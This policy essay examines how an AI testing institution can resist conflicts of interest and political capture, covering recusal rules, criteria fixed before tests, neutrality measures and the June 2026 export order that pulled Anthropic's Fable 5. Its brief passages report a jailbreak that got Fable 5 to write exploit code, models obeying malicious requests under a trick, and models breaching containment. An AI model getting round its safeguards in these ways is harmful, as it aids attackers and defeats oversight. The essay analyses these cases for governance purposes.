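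An alert needs the support of a majority of the panel's members, which means 31 when all 60 seats are filled. If ten members recused themselves, an alert would still need 31 of the remaining 50, or 62 percent. A careful recusal rule could therefore make it harder to warn about the companies with the most former employees on the panel. A better rule would require a majority of only the members who are free to vote. The pay rules also slightly discourage alerts, because the Commission pays members for tasks that the AI Office requests but not for alerts they prepare on their own initiative.

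The panel started late. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July 2025, in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts during the year before it gained its full powers in August 2026. But the Commission appointed the members only on 1 June 2026, two months before that year ended.

No public record shows that the panel had sent an alert by late November 2026, but its members had taken a less formal step. After a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models, they contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says the questions covered every case in which a model had breached containment and what the companies had changed since. The Commission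 did not name the members who wrote the questions, so outsiders cannot tell whether any former OpenAI employees recused themselves.

The lack of a public alert is also weaker evidence than it looks. The regulation requires the Commission to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, with some exceptions for secrets, but does not list alerts among the documents to publish. The AI Office could receive and close an alert without the public learning of either step.

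### The UN panel

The United Nations has its own Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence. Its 40 members summarize existing research in an annual report and do not test models, so a member with a conflict of interest could affect what governments believe about AI in general but could not clear or condemn a particular product. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) for the panel require two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

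More than 2,600 people applied or were nominated for the UN's artificial intelligence panel. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, and he then recommended 40 of them. On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint them for three-year terms. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Ukraine and Tunisia abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

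The United States objected mainly to the panel's existence, which its representative called an overreach of the UN's mandate. But it also complained about "the nontransparent way" the UN chose the members, the Inquirer reported. The second complaint deserves an answer even from people who reject the first. With 65 candidates for each seat, the selectors had a great deal of discretion, and the UN could have made their work easier to check by publishing the shortlist and the reasons for each choice.

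Ukraine objected to one expert, who had been nominated by Russia. Its representative said the expert had close links to Russian institutions, including a role in managing a state-owned bank, and might have a conflict of interest. Because the Assembly voted on the whole list, Ukraine could not oppose that appointment without opposing the other 39. A separate vote on each name would have solved this problem but would also have let governments block any scientist whose views they disliked. An independent ethics committee that examined each objection before the vote would have been safer.

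Britain asked the new members to agree on how they would handle differences of opinion and to publish the procedure. A published procedure matters more for a body with 40 members from rival countries than for a small group of testers, because a report that everyone can sign may leave out the points its members dispute.

### The dismissal of the vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices advises the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should receive which vaccines. Insurers generally have to cover the vaccines it recommends if the CDC adopts the recommendation. On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members.

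Kennedy said that persistent conflicts of interest had plagued the committee, that it had become a rubber stamp for vaccines, and that only a "clean sweep" would restore public confidence. His department also justified the dismissals by noting that the Biden administration had appointed every sitting member, 13 of them in 2024, and that the Trump administration could not otherwise have chosen a majority until 2028. Staggered terms are meant to delay a new administration in this way.

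Concern about drug company money on such committees has a historical basis. A study by Genevieve Kanter and colleagues found that about 43 percent of the committee's members reported a financial conflict in 2000. By 2024 the share had fallen to 5 percent. Members with a conflict had to declare it and abstain from related votes. Kennedy relied partly on a 2009 inspector general's report about CDC advisers, but its most striking figure, 97 percent, was the share of disclosure forms with missing information, not the share of advisers with conflicts. He did not say which of the 17 members had which conflict, as a case-by-case rule would have required.

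The dismissed members wrote in a medical journal that the decision had badly weakened the country's vaccine program. Bill Cassidy, a Republican senator and doctor who had voted to confirm Kennedy, said he feared the secretary would fill the committee with people who knew nothing about vaccines except suspicion.

Kennedy named eight replacements two days after the dismissals. One withdrew during a review of his financial holdings. Two others, Martin Kulldorff and Robert Malone, had worked as expert witnesses in lawsuits against Merck, a vaccine manufacturer. Such work is a financial tie to one side of a dispute about vaccines, though it does not prove bias. A government that dismisses 17 people over conflicts of interest should apply the same standard to their replacements.

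The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups had already sued Kennedy over changes to COVID vaccine advice, and they later challenged the new committee. In March 2026 Brian Murphy, a federal judge in Boston, found that Kennedy had probably broken the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced". By his count, only six of the 15 members then serving had meaningful experience with vaccines. He suspended most of the members' appointments and the new committee's votes. The ruling was preliminary, and the health department disputed it.

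The choice of replacements was more legally vulnerable than the dismissals. A secretary can usually dismiss outside advisers, so fixed terms gave the 17 members little protection, but the law limits whom the secretary may appoint. A statute for an AI institution could restrict both dismissals and appointments. It could allow dismissal of an adviser only after a written finding about that person, and define the expertise that the panel as a whole must have precisely enough for a judge to check.

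### Scientific integrity rules and the "gold standard" order

Scientists who work inside an agency depend on its scientific integrity policy. Such policies usually forbid officials from suppressing or altering findings for political reasons, let scientists correct public descriptions of their work, and provide a way to complain. They spread through the US government after President Barack Obama ordered them in 2009. In 2021 President Joe Biden told agencies to assign enforcement to a senior career employee, someone who keeps the job when the government changes.

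The policies offer little protection if officials can break them without consequences. In September 2019 Trump wrongly said that Hurricane Dorian threatened Alabama, and government forecasters in Birmingham told the public that it did not. Leaders of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which, like the US center, is part of the Commerce Department, then issued an unsigned statement criticizing the forecasters. An independent review found in 2020 that the agency's acting head, Neil Jacobs, had violated its integrity policy. He kept his post, and in October 2025 the Senate confirmed him as the agency's permanent head.

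Trump's Executive Order 14303 of 23 May 2025, "Restoring Gold Standard Science", replaced the Biden-era rules. Under the new standard, science should be reproducible, transparent about its uncertainty, open to unbiased peer review and free of conflicts of interest, among other qualities. Agencies must consider dissenting views and generally publish the data and models behind influential scientific conclusions.

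Few scientists object to those aims. In 2015 a large project repeated 100 psychology experiments and got statistically significant results in 36 percent, compared with 97 percent of the originals. The order cites several failures in government science, including a federal assessment of right whales that relied on worst-case assumptions.

Critics object mainly to who enforces the order. It makes a political appointee in each agency responsible for handling alleged violations, correcting scientific information and referring employees for possible discipline. Thousands of scientists signed an open letter warning that appointees could use these powers to discredit research they disliked. Defenders can reply that agency heads have always been responsible for what their agencies publish, and that career scientists should not be the only judges of their colleagues. That is a good reason to involve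 outsiders, but not to put someone in charge who owes the job to the president.

The order's demand for reproducibility is hard to meet in AI testing because outsiders cannot repeat a test on an unreleased model with secret questions. The order allows exceptions for national security and confidential business information, but an appointee could allow secrecy only for convenient findings and reject others as impossible to reproduce. An AI institution could reduce this risk by having a second government team repeat important tests under the same secrecy, and by letting a career official, advised by outside scientists, rule on complaints.

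### A worked recusal

Suppose an engineer named Dana spent three years testing models at company A and joins the institution a month after leaving. She still owns $300,000 of A's shares, which she cannot sell until the company arranges a sale. She disclosed this before she received an offer.

Dana's shares in company A restrict her work more than her other conflicts do. A harsh finding about a rival, company B, could raise the value of her shares, so she has a financial interest in the test results of both companies. US law generally forbids federal employees to work on matters that affect their own finances. Until she sells the shares, Dana should stay away from every test that could shift business between A and its competitors.

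After the sale, the main concerns are Dana's loyalty, resentment and knowledge of A's secrets. The table assumes a cooling-off period that ends two years after she left A. The usual federal period is one year, but after two years A will probably have replaced most of the models she worked on. "Shared" means that Dana may contribute in writing, while a colleague without ties to the companies involved makes and signs the decision.

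| Task | While she holds A's shares | After the sale, until two years after she left A | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing A's models or drafting findings about them | Closed | Closed | Open, except for models she helped build |
| Negotiating access with A | Closed | Closed | Open |
| Testing B's models | Closed | Shared | Open |
| Designing a test that every company will face | Closed | Shared | Open |
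| Explaining A's published methods to colleagues | Shared | Shared | Open |
| Studying evaluation awareness in older models that no company still sells | Open | Open | Open |

The restrictions should also cover informal influence. Dana should not see drafts about A or join meetings about those drafts, and the institution can enforce this by limiting her access to the files. If colleagues urgently need a fact that only she knows, they can ask in writing and keep her answer with the test record. They cannot ask for A's confidential information, which she has promised to protect.

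A career ethics officer outside the testing team should apply the table and publish any exception with its reason and end date. Readers could then compare exceptions across companies. Even if each exception looked reasonable on its own, they could see whether former employees of the president's allies regularly received exceptions while former employees of a company out of favor never did.

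## Fixing test criteria before the results are known

Testers with no conflicts of interest can still reach a convenient finding if they, or the officials above them, choose the criteria after seeing the results. A model might fail nine tasks and pass one, or pass only with ten times the usual computing budget. Someone who knows this can, without falsifying anything, pick the tasks, budget and passing mark that give the answer they want, and defend each choice as reasonable.

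Medical researchers, too, could once choose a trial's main outcome after seeing the results. Public registration of trials required them to name it in advance. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined 55 large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, after registration began, only 2 did. Other things about the trials changed too, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

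### What to write down before a test

The plan should name one specific risk and list the tasks that will test for it. "Cyber danger" is too vague, because a model can succeed at one kind of attack and fail at another. In UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's model took over a simulated office network but could not complete a second simulation, this one of industrial equipment. The institute warned against reading much into the failure, because the model got stuck on ordinary computers before it reached the industrial part. An official who wanted to reassure the public could have cited only that failure.

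The plan also has to identify the exact version of the model, because developers save many versions, called checkpoints, during training. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that people disagreed about whether Mythos Preview was much better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 partly because some were discussing an early checkpoint and others a much stronger one from April.

Test criteria need to be just as precise about safeguards. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US center CAISI turned off the filters on American models to measure their capabilities, and turned them on to measure what the public versions would refuse. Both settings are legitimate, but a tester who could choose between them after seeing the results could make the same model look dangerous or safe.

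The limit on a model's effort is easier to overlook. Testers usually cap the number of tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes, and a model with a higher cap can try more approaches. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) describes a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. The institute keeps the cap fixed so that results are comparable over time, although the cap understates what models can do. Under it, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt, and it did the same on the sixth once the testers removed the cap. Prompt wording also affects scores. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, mathematics scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without a prompt that the Chinese developer had supplied.

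Finally, the plan should state the number of runs, the threshold and the rule for exceptions. Elected officials should decide how much risk is acceptable, but testers have to turn that decision into a threshold they can apply to a score. The rule for exceptions covers crashed servers, refusals and models that cheat. For example, testers might repeat a failed run once and report the result as missing if it fails again.

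A plan for a held-out test has to stay secret for a while. The institution can still give a dated copy to an outside auditor, or publish a digital fingerprint of the file that would reveal any later change.

### One simulated attack under three rules

In UK AISI's simulated office network, "The Last Ones", an attacker has to complete 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In the spring of 2026, its testers gave each model ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. One checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed all the steps in three attempts, and a later checkpoint did so in six.

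Ten runs give only a rough idea of how often a model would succeed over hundreds of runs. Statisticians express this uncertainty as an interval, and the Wilson interval works reasonably well for small samples. If a model succeeds in a share *p* of *n* runs, the 95 percent interval is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

For 3 successes in 10 runs, the interval is 0.356 ± 0.248, or about 11 to 60 percent. For 6 in 10, it is about 31 to 83 percent. The table applies three rules that an institution might plausibly adopt. It also adds GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3, a Chinese model assessed in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

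| Model | Runs finished | 95% interval | Finishes at least once | Finishes at least half the time | Lower bound above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 2–40% | Crosses | Does not cross | Does not cross |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% | Crosses | Does not cross | Does not cross |
| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 11–60% | Crosses | Does not cross | Does not cross |
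| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 31–83% | Crosses | Crosses | Does not cross |

An official who saw these results before choosing a rule could declare all four models dangerous, or only Anthropic's latest, or none. Each rule is defensible. "At least once" suits an attack that a criminal can easily repeat until it works, "at least half the time" a danger that depends on reliability, and the lower bound a government that wants strong evidence before it restricts a product.

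The intervals for the two Mythos checkpoints overlap widely, so these runs alone do not establish that the later one is better. If the two were equally capable and finished nine runs between them, a split at least as uneven as 6 to 3 would occur by chance about 37 percent of the time. The industrial simulation provides other evidence of improvement, because the later checkpoint finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and no model had finished it before.

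The number of runs can also change the outcome. A model that succeeds 2 percent of the time has an 18 percent chance of finishing at least once in ten runs, and an 87 percent chance in a hundred. Someone who wants a model to cross the "at least once" line can keep testing. The lower-bound rule is hard to meet with ten runs, because even 8 successes give a lower bound of 49 percent. A model that finishes 60 percent of its runs would need about a hundred runs to meet it, which could use 10 billion tokens.

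Whichever rule the institution chooses, the result comes from a simulation with no defenders and no penalties for setting off alarms. UK AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. The plan should state that limit too, so that nobody notices it for the first time when an ally's model passes the threshold.

### The equal-treatment test

Setting criteria in advance does not help much if an institution writes a separate set for each company. Equal treatment means using the same tasks, settings and publication rule for all companies, whether they are domestic or foreign and whether or not the government favors them. A reader can check for this by asking whether the institution would have run the same test in the same way, and published the result, if the model had come from a company the government liked more or less.

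The two reports on DeepSeek by CAISI, the US center, are a good example because the political pressure was obvious. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models. When CAISI released the first report on 30 September 2025, Lutnick called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". CAISI (2026) published the second, on DeepSeek V4 Pro, the following May without such a statement.

| | September 2025 | May 2026 |
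|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek models | R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | V4 Pro |
| American models for comparison | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Opus 4.6 |
| Benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) | 19 | 9 for capability |
| Capability | Best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks | About eight months behind the American frontier |
| Cost | One American model cost 35% less on average for similar results | V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on 5 of 7 benchmarks |
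| Resistance to misuse | Obeyed 94% of malicious requests under a common trick, against 8% for American models | No result |
| Chinese Communist Party narratives | Four times as many as American models | No result |

The May report uses a method from school testing to combine its benchmarks. The method gives each model a capability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The model's chance of success is 1/(1 + *e*^−(θ − δ)), which is 50 percent when θ and δ are equal. On the published scale, every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

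The center took some care to treat DeepSeek fairly. It ran V4 Pro with the developer's recommended settings and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to rule out a faulty setup. It also reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on most benchmarks, which did not match what Lutnick had been saying about Chinese AI.

The choice of benchmarks is harder to check. DeepSeek's figures put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old, while the center's put it level with one about eight months old. The center says it "pre-committed" to its benchmarks and did not choose them by their results. That is the right practice, but the report doesn't date the commitment or cite a document recording it. One of the report's charts shows only those of the center's benchmarks on which V4 Pro trailed, although a table elsewhere in it has the full set.

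Two months later, for its GLM-5.2 assessment, the center dropped ARC-AGI-2, an abstract reasoning test that had carried a fifth of the weight in May, and added a test of exploiting software flaws. It may have had good reasons for the change, but it did not give them. DeepSeek had trailed badly on the abstract reasoning test, so the change does not obviously favor the American side.

Evaluators cannot always test models in identical settings. The center reached American models through their companies' services, but downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers. It therefore tested the Chinese models' refusals without any filters their developers might add online, and warned that testing through the developers' services could give different results. Its results fairly represent what a business that downloads the model would see, but not what someone using the developer's website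 would see. The best comparison would include a downloadable American model tested in the same way.

Eric Hartford, who develops open models, attacked the 2025 report for turning open science into a security scare. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he says the report contains no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or data theft. The center does not claim in its summary to have found any, so he is mainly objecting to the framing. But a body ordered to look for backdoors should say plainly when it finds none, and the summary does not mention them.

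Agreement with earlier warnings is weak support for the DeepSeek evaluation, though a supporter quoted in Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) said that it "confirms what people have long warned". British tests that point the same way are a better defense. UK AISI ran its own tests of V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 and found a gap of four to seven months between open and closed models. The US center judged GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of an American model released four months earlier. The two institutes work together, so the British tests are not a fully independent check.

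The center does worst on the publication rule. In May 2026 it said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, but five that it published between September 2025 and July 2026 were all of Chinese models, with American ones included only for comparison. In its AI Action Plan, the administration had told the center to evaluate Chinese models, and agreements with American companies may limit what it can reveal about unreleased products. Neither reason explains why it could not publish a similar report on an American model already on sale. The text of the joint assessment of Kimi K3 refers to "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" without naming them.

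Two of the five reports came out in July, after officials had reportedly told the center to stop publishing. The order either did not cover Chinese models or had stopped applying to them. That weakens the argument that officials held back flattering and embarrassing reports alike.

### The order on "woke AI"

Some criteria have political content before anyone runs a test. On 23 July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The order concerns purchasing rather than safety, but NIST says the US center's procurement agreement covers USAi, the government's shared AI service. So a future official could well ask the center to test for neutrality.

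The aim is defensible. Taxpayers of every party pay for these models, and a government should not answer the public with one that favors a party. However, the order's main example of bias comes from one side of politics. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) notes that the order names "diversity, equity, and inclusion" among the agendas to exclude.

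The White House budget director, Russell Vought, issued the implementing guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), that December. It sets no test and no passing score. Agencies must ask sellers for a usage policy, a technical summary of the model, user guides and a way to report biased answers. They may also ask for the results of the seller's own bias tests. A seller that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract. The guidance expires after two years unless the budget director extends it.

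Its definition of neutrality would be difficult to test. Developers must not "intentionally encode" partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Two models could therefore give identical answers and get different verdicts, because one developer intended the slant and the other did not, or because only one published its instructions to the model. A tester who sees only the answers cannot tell these cases apart.

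In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) objects that companies assess themselves and that agencies need to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". She also alleges uneven enforcement. Her organization and others had warned the budget office that Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, repeated Holocaust denial and claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, but the government kept expanding its use. Some of that use is military, and the guidance does not bind national security systems. Still, without a common test for all models, officials cannot easily show that they treated Grok like its competitors.

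One argument for leaving the test out is that an official measure of neutrality would give each new administration a way to punish companies whose models contradict its views. Vague guidance that relies on sellers' documents gives it less basis for doing so, but also leaves more to the discretion of whoever decides whether to cancel a contract.

### Whether neutrality can be measured

In 2025 the US center tried to measure one kind of political slant. It asked models 190 questions about Chinese history and politics and counted how often they echoed inaccurate party narratives, according to the security news site iHLS. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives rates for DeepSeek V3.1 of 5 percent in English and 12 percent in Chinese, against 2 to 3 percent for American models. The headline figure of "four times" can therefore describe a model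 that usually did not repeat the party's line.

Language made an even larger difference in CAISI's test of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Chinese model. The model agreed with about 26 percent of party talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English. CAISI had enlarged its set of questions since the DeepSeek report, and it rightly warned readers not to compare the two reports' scores directly.

This kind of test is feasible because a government has published the positions that testers look for. To treat countries equally, the center would also have to check whether American models repeat the American government's false claims, which would be much more awkward for a body in the Commerce Department. By May 2026, the center's reports no longer included the Chinese scores, so the gap that Khanna complained about began before the reported June order.

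Domestic politics is harder because people disagree about which answer is neutral. Early researchers often gave models a political questionnaire and plotted the result on a left-right scale. Paul Röttger and colleagues showed in 2024 that this was unreliable because models gave different answers when they could respond freely instead of choosing from a list, and when the researchers reworded the instructions.

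Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge the answers of 24 models to 30 political questions. Both Republicans and Democrats tended to see a left-wing slant, though Republicans saw more of it. Instructing the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant. Agreement between the parties makes the result more credible, but the study measured how the answers seemed to Americans at one time, and a true statement can seem slanted if one party has rejected it.

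The companies have built their own tests. OpenAI (2025) wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, phrased from different political positions, and checked whether its models expressed opinions, covered only one side or dismissed the user's view. Anthropic (2025) used 1,350 pairs of requests that ask for the same help from opposite sides, such as an essay for and an essay against a policy, and had a model grade whether the two responses were equally helpful. Its own models scored 94 and 95 percent for even-handedness, compared with 97 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Meta's Llama 4. It counts in Anthropic's favor that it published its method and that two competitors scored higher, but it still chose the topics and the grader.

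Grok's high score is consistent with Hickok's complaint, because a model can treat opposite requests evenly and still state falsehoods. The order requires both truth and neutrality, which can conflict. If the evidence strongly favors one side of a dispute about vaccines, a model that gives both sides equal weight passes a symmetry test but misleads the user.

Testers can therefore consistently measure some departures from neutrality, such as unequal refusals or unequal effort on mirrored requests, but they cannot certify that a model is neutral. An institution that has to test for neutrality should use graders from different parties, report each measure separately, and keep the results separate from its findings on weapons and cyberattacks. Otherwise a dispute about a model's politics could discredit a warning about its danger.

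### Changing criteria without suspicion

Test criteria have to change as models improve. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks in UK AISI's narrow cyber suite on every attempt, even under the token cap, so the suite can no longer measure how much the next model improves. The institute is building harder simulations with active defenders. Scores will probably fall when it introduces them, and if the first model tested comes from a developer friendly with the government, the lower score could make a real danger appear to have faded.

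To prevent this, the institution can give each set of criteria a version number and print it on every finding. It should also run some of the same models under the old and new versions, so that readers can tell a change in the models from a change in the test, and give a written reason for each change. The center's web page on the first DeepSeek report carries an "updated" date almost two months after its release but does not list what changed. The edit may have been trivial, but a one-line note would have let readers check.

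Public comment lets companies and outside scientists object before a change affects anyone. The center has experience with this. NIST records that, under its first name, the center issued a second public draft of its guidelines. Companies will use public comment to ask for easier tests, so the institution should publish their comments and its replies. For held-out tests, it can consult on the task type and scoring without revealing the questions.

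A delay before new test criteria apply makes it harder to aim a change at a particular model. The delay has to be short, because a year of consultation would outlast most models. Thirty days for comment and another thirty before the change takes effect might be enough. A model already under test would finish under the old criteria. If testers discover an urgent new danger, they can test for it at once, as long as they run the same test on comparable models from other companies and label the result as supplementary until the delay has passed.

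## Giving a company notice and a hearing on a finding

Testers can make mistakes even when they apply criteria fixed in advance. They may test an outdated checkpoint, switch off a filter that the public version always uses, or count a harmless answer as dangerous. The company that built the model is often best placed to spot such errors, but it also has the strongest motive to claim errors that do not exist. A fair procedure lets the company make its case to someone with no stake in the outcome. It also makes partisan capture harder, because an official who wants to punish a disfavored company has to show evidence that the company can challenge.

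### From the first notice to a court

The institution should start with a written notice that identifies the model version, the danger and the threshold the model appears to have crossed. If time is short, staff can phone first, but the two sides may later disagree about who said what.

The company then needs to see the evidence, which is the prompts, the settings and the full record of what its model did. There is less reason to keep this evidence from the company than from the public, since the company already has the model and cannot repair a flaw it has not seen. Held-out tests are an exception, because a developer could train its next model on the questions. The institution can show the company a sample of the questions and let an outside expert inspect the rest. If some of the evidence comes from spies, the company should at least get an unclassified summary.

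The time a company gets to reply should depend on the test, because a developer can often rerun a short computer test within a day, while a dispute about biological danger may need weeks of laboratory work. Every company that faces the same test should get the same amount of time. The institution attaches the reply to its finding but does not let the company edit the finding, since that would make industry capture more likely.

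If the dispute continues, a reviewer who did not run the test should hear both sides and answer the company's main points in writing. The company could appeal on limited grounds, such as an unexplained departure from the published criteria, and then go to court. Judges are poorly equipped to decide how dangerous a model is, but they can check whether officials considered the evidence and followed their own rules.

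The US center would not have the staff to hold a formal hearing after every evaluation, and a rich company could use hearings to stall. A reasonable compromise is to accept a written reply to any finding and hold hearings only on findings that could lead to a restriction.

### How much procedure a company is owed

American courts use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much procedure the Constitution requires. George Eldridge lost his disability benefits after officials concluded from medical reports that he had recovered. They had given him their reasons and a chance to reply in writing, but no hearing in person before the payments stopped. The Supreme Court ruled that he was not entitled to a hearing that early.

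The justices weighed how much Eldridge stood to lose, the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure and how much a hearing would reduce it, and the burden a hearing would place on the government. His loss was serious, but he would get back pay if he won a later hearing. The medical reports were fairly reliable, and hearings for everyone in his position would have been expensive.

An AI company is usually richer than Eldridge, but nobody compensates it for customers who leave during a mistaken shutdown. The shutdown also harms those customers. The risk of error is lower in scoring a fixed set of tasks than in judging a new jailbreak (a technique for getting around a model's safeguards), because the industry has no agreed scale for how serious a jailbreak is.

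A rough calculation can show when the hearing should come before the order. Let *r* be the amount by which a hearing lowers the probability of a mistaken order, and *L* the loss from such an order. Let *a* be the probability, per day of delay, of a serious attack that the order would have prevented, *H* the harm from that attack, and *t* the length of the delay in days. Ignoring the cost of the hearing itself, it is worth holding first if:

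*r* × *L* > *a* × *H* × *t*

Suppose a mistaken shutdown costs $100 million and a hearing lowers its probability from 30 to 10 percent, which makes the hearing worth $20 million. If each day of delay adds a one in 1,000 chance of an attack that does $10 billion of damage, waiting costs an expected $10 million a day, and the hearing is worth holding only if it takes less than two days. But if attackers can get nearly the same help from other models, the shutdown would prevent few attacks. If each day of delay then adds only a one in 10,000 chance of an attack, waiting costs $1 million a day, and a hearing can take almost three weeks. The institution should therefore find out early whether other models have the same capability.

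The *Mathews* test applies only if the company has an interest that the Constitution protects. The government could argue that nobody has a right to trade with foreigners, as the Supreme Court held in a 1904 case about imported tea. The company could cite a 2014 appeals court ruling about Ralls, a Chinese-owned firm that President Obama had ordered to sell its wind farm projects near a naval base in Oregon. The judges held that even in a national security case the firm was entitled to notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it. Congress could avoid this dispute by writing those rights into a statute.

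### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday, 9 June 2026. It is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which went only to selected organizations that defend computer systems, but it has stronger safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around some of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described the problem to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on Thursday and said he was also worried about other companies' models.

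A company source told Axios that the government phoned Anthropic at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without giving further details (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). The binding order arrived by formal letter at 5:21 p.m., which by this account was four hours and 21 minutes after Anthropic's first warning.

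Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and News Times carried its report as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic needed a license "until further notice" before it gave any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. It risked criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

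Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell one company that it needs a license for a particular export. The letter takes effect at once, without public consultation. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule about exports that foreign military intelligence services might obtain.

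Lawyers disagreed about whether these powers cover a chatbot. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) finds the legal framework plausible at first sight but doubts that remote use of a model counts as an export. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is generally not an export. The military intelligence rule also applies to particular countries, such as China and Russia, while the order covered citizens of every foreign country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the order's legal basis "novel and uncertain".

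No court ruled on these doubts. Export control law exempts the department from the statute under which companies normally challenge federal agencies, so a challenger must argue that the order was unconstitutional or beyond the department's powers. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. It dropped the suit after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, which represented it. Lutnick or a successor can therefore send a similar letter before any court has decided whether the first was lawful.

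On 26 June Lutnick let approved organizations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, but left Fable 5 restricted. He reserved the right to change the list of organizations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June, 18 days after imposing the controls, he lifted them on both models, and Fable 5's users regained access the next day.

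### What each side said

In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blames the order on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that he had refused. Another official called the order "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Officials had some reason for alarm, because Anthropic itself had described models of this class as too dangerous for general release without safeguards, and a way around the safeguards had reportedly been found.

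Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, describes a narrow jailbreak that revealed a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had made a similar argument two days earlier in an essay that also asked for protection against political favoritism. Sources close to the company told Fox Business that it had never refused to fix anything.

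Both accounts could be partly true. A company willing to repair a flaw may still refuse to withdraw a product within 90 minutes, and a frightened official could easily take that as a refusal to cooperate. The two sides also disagreed about whether Amodei had been hard to reach. A one-page notice stating the flaw, the evidence and the choice between repair and withdrawal would have settled most of the dispute.

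More time to reply might also have helped the company. Its 12 June statement did not mention that Fable had produced working code to exploit one of the flaws. Anthropic disclosed this on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), after two weeks of reviewing the report with the government and Amazon. By then it had tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration. That is a strong reply if it holds up, but the company ran the tests on its own behalf, so a reviewer should have a second team repeat them.

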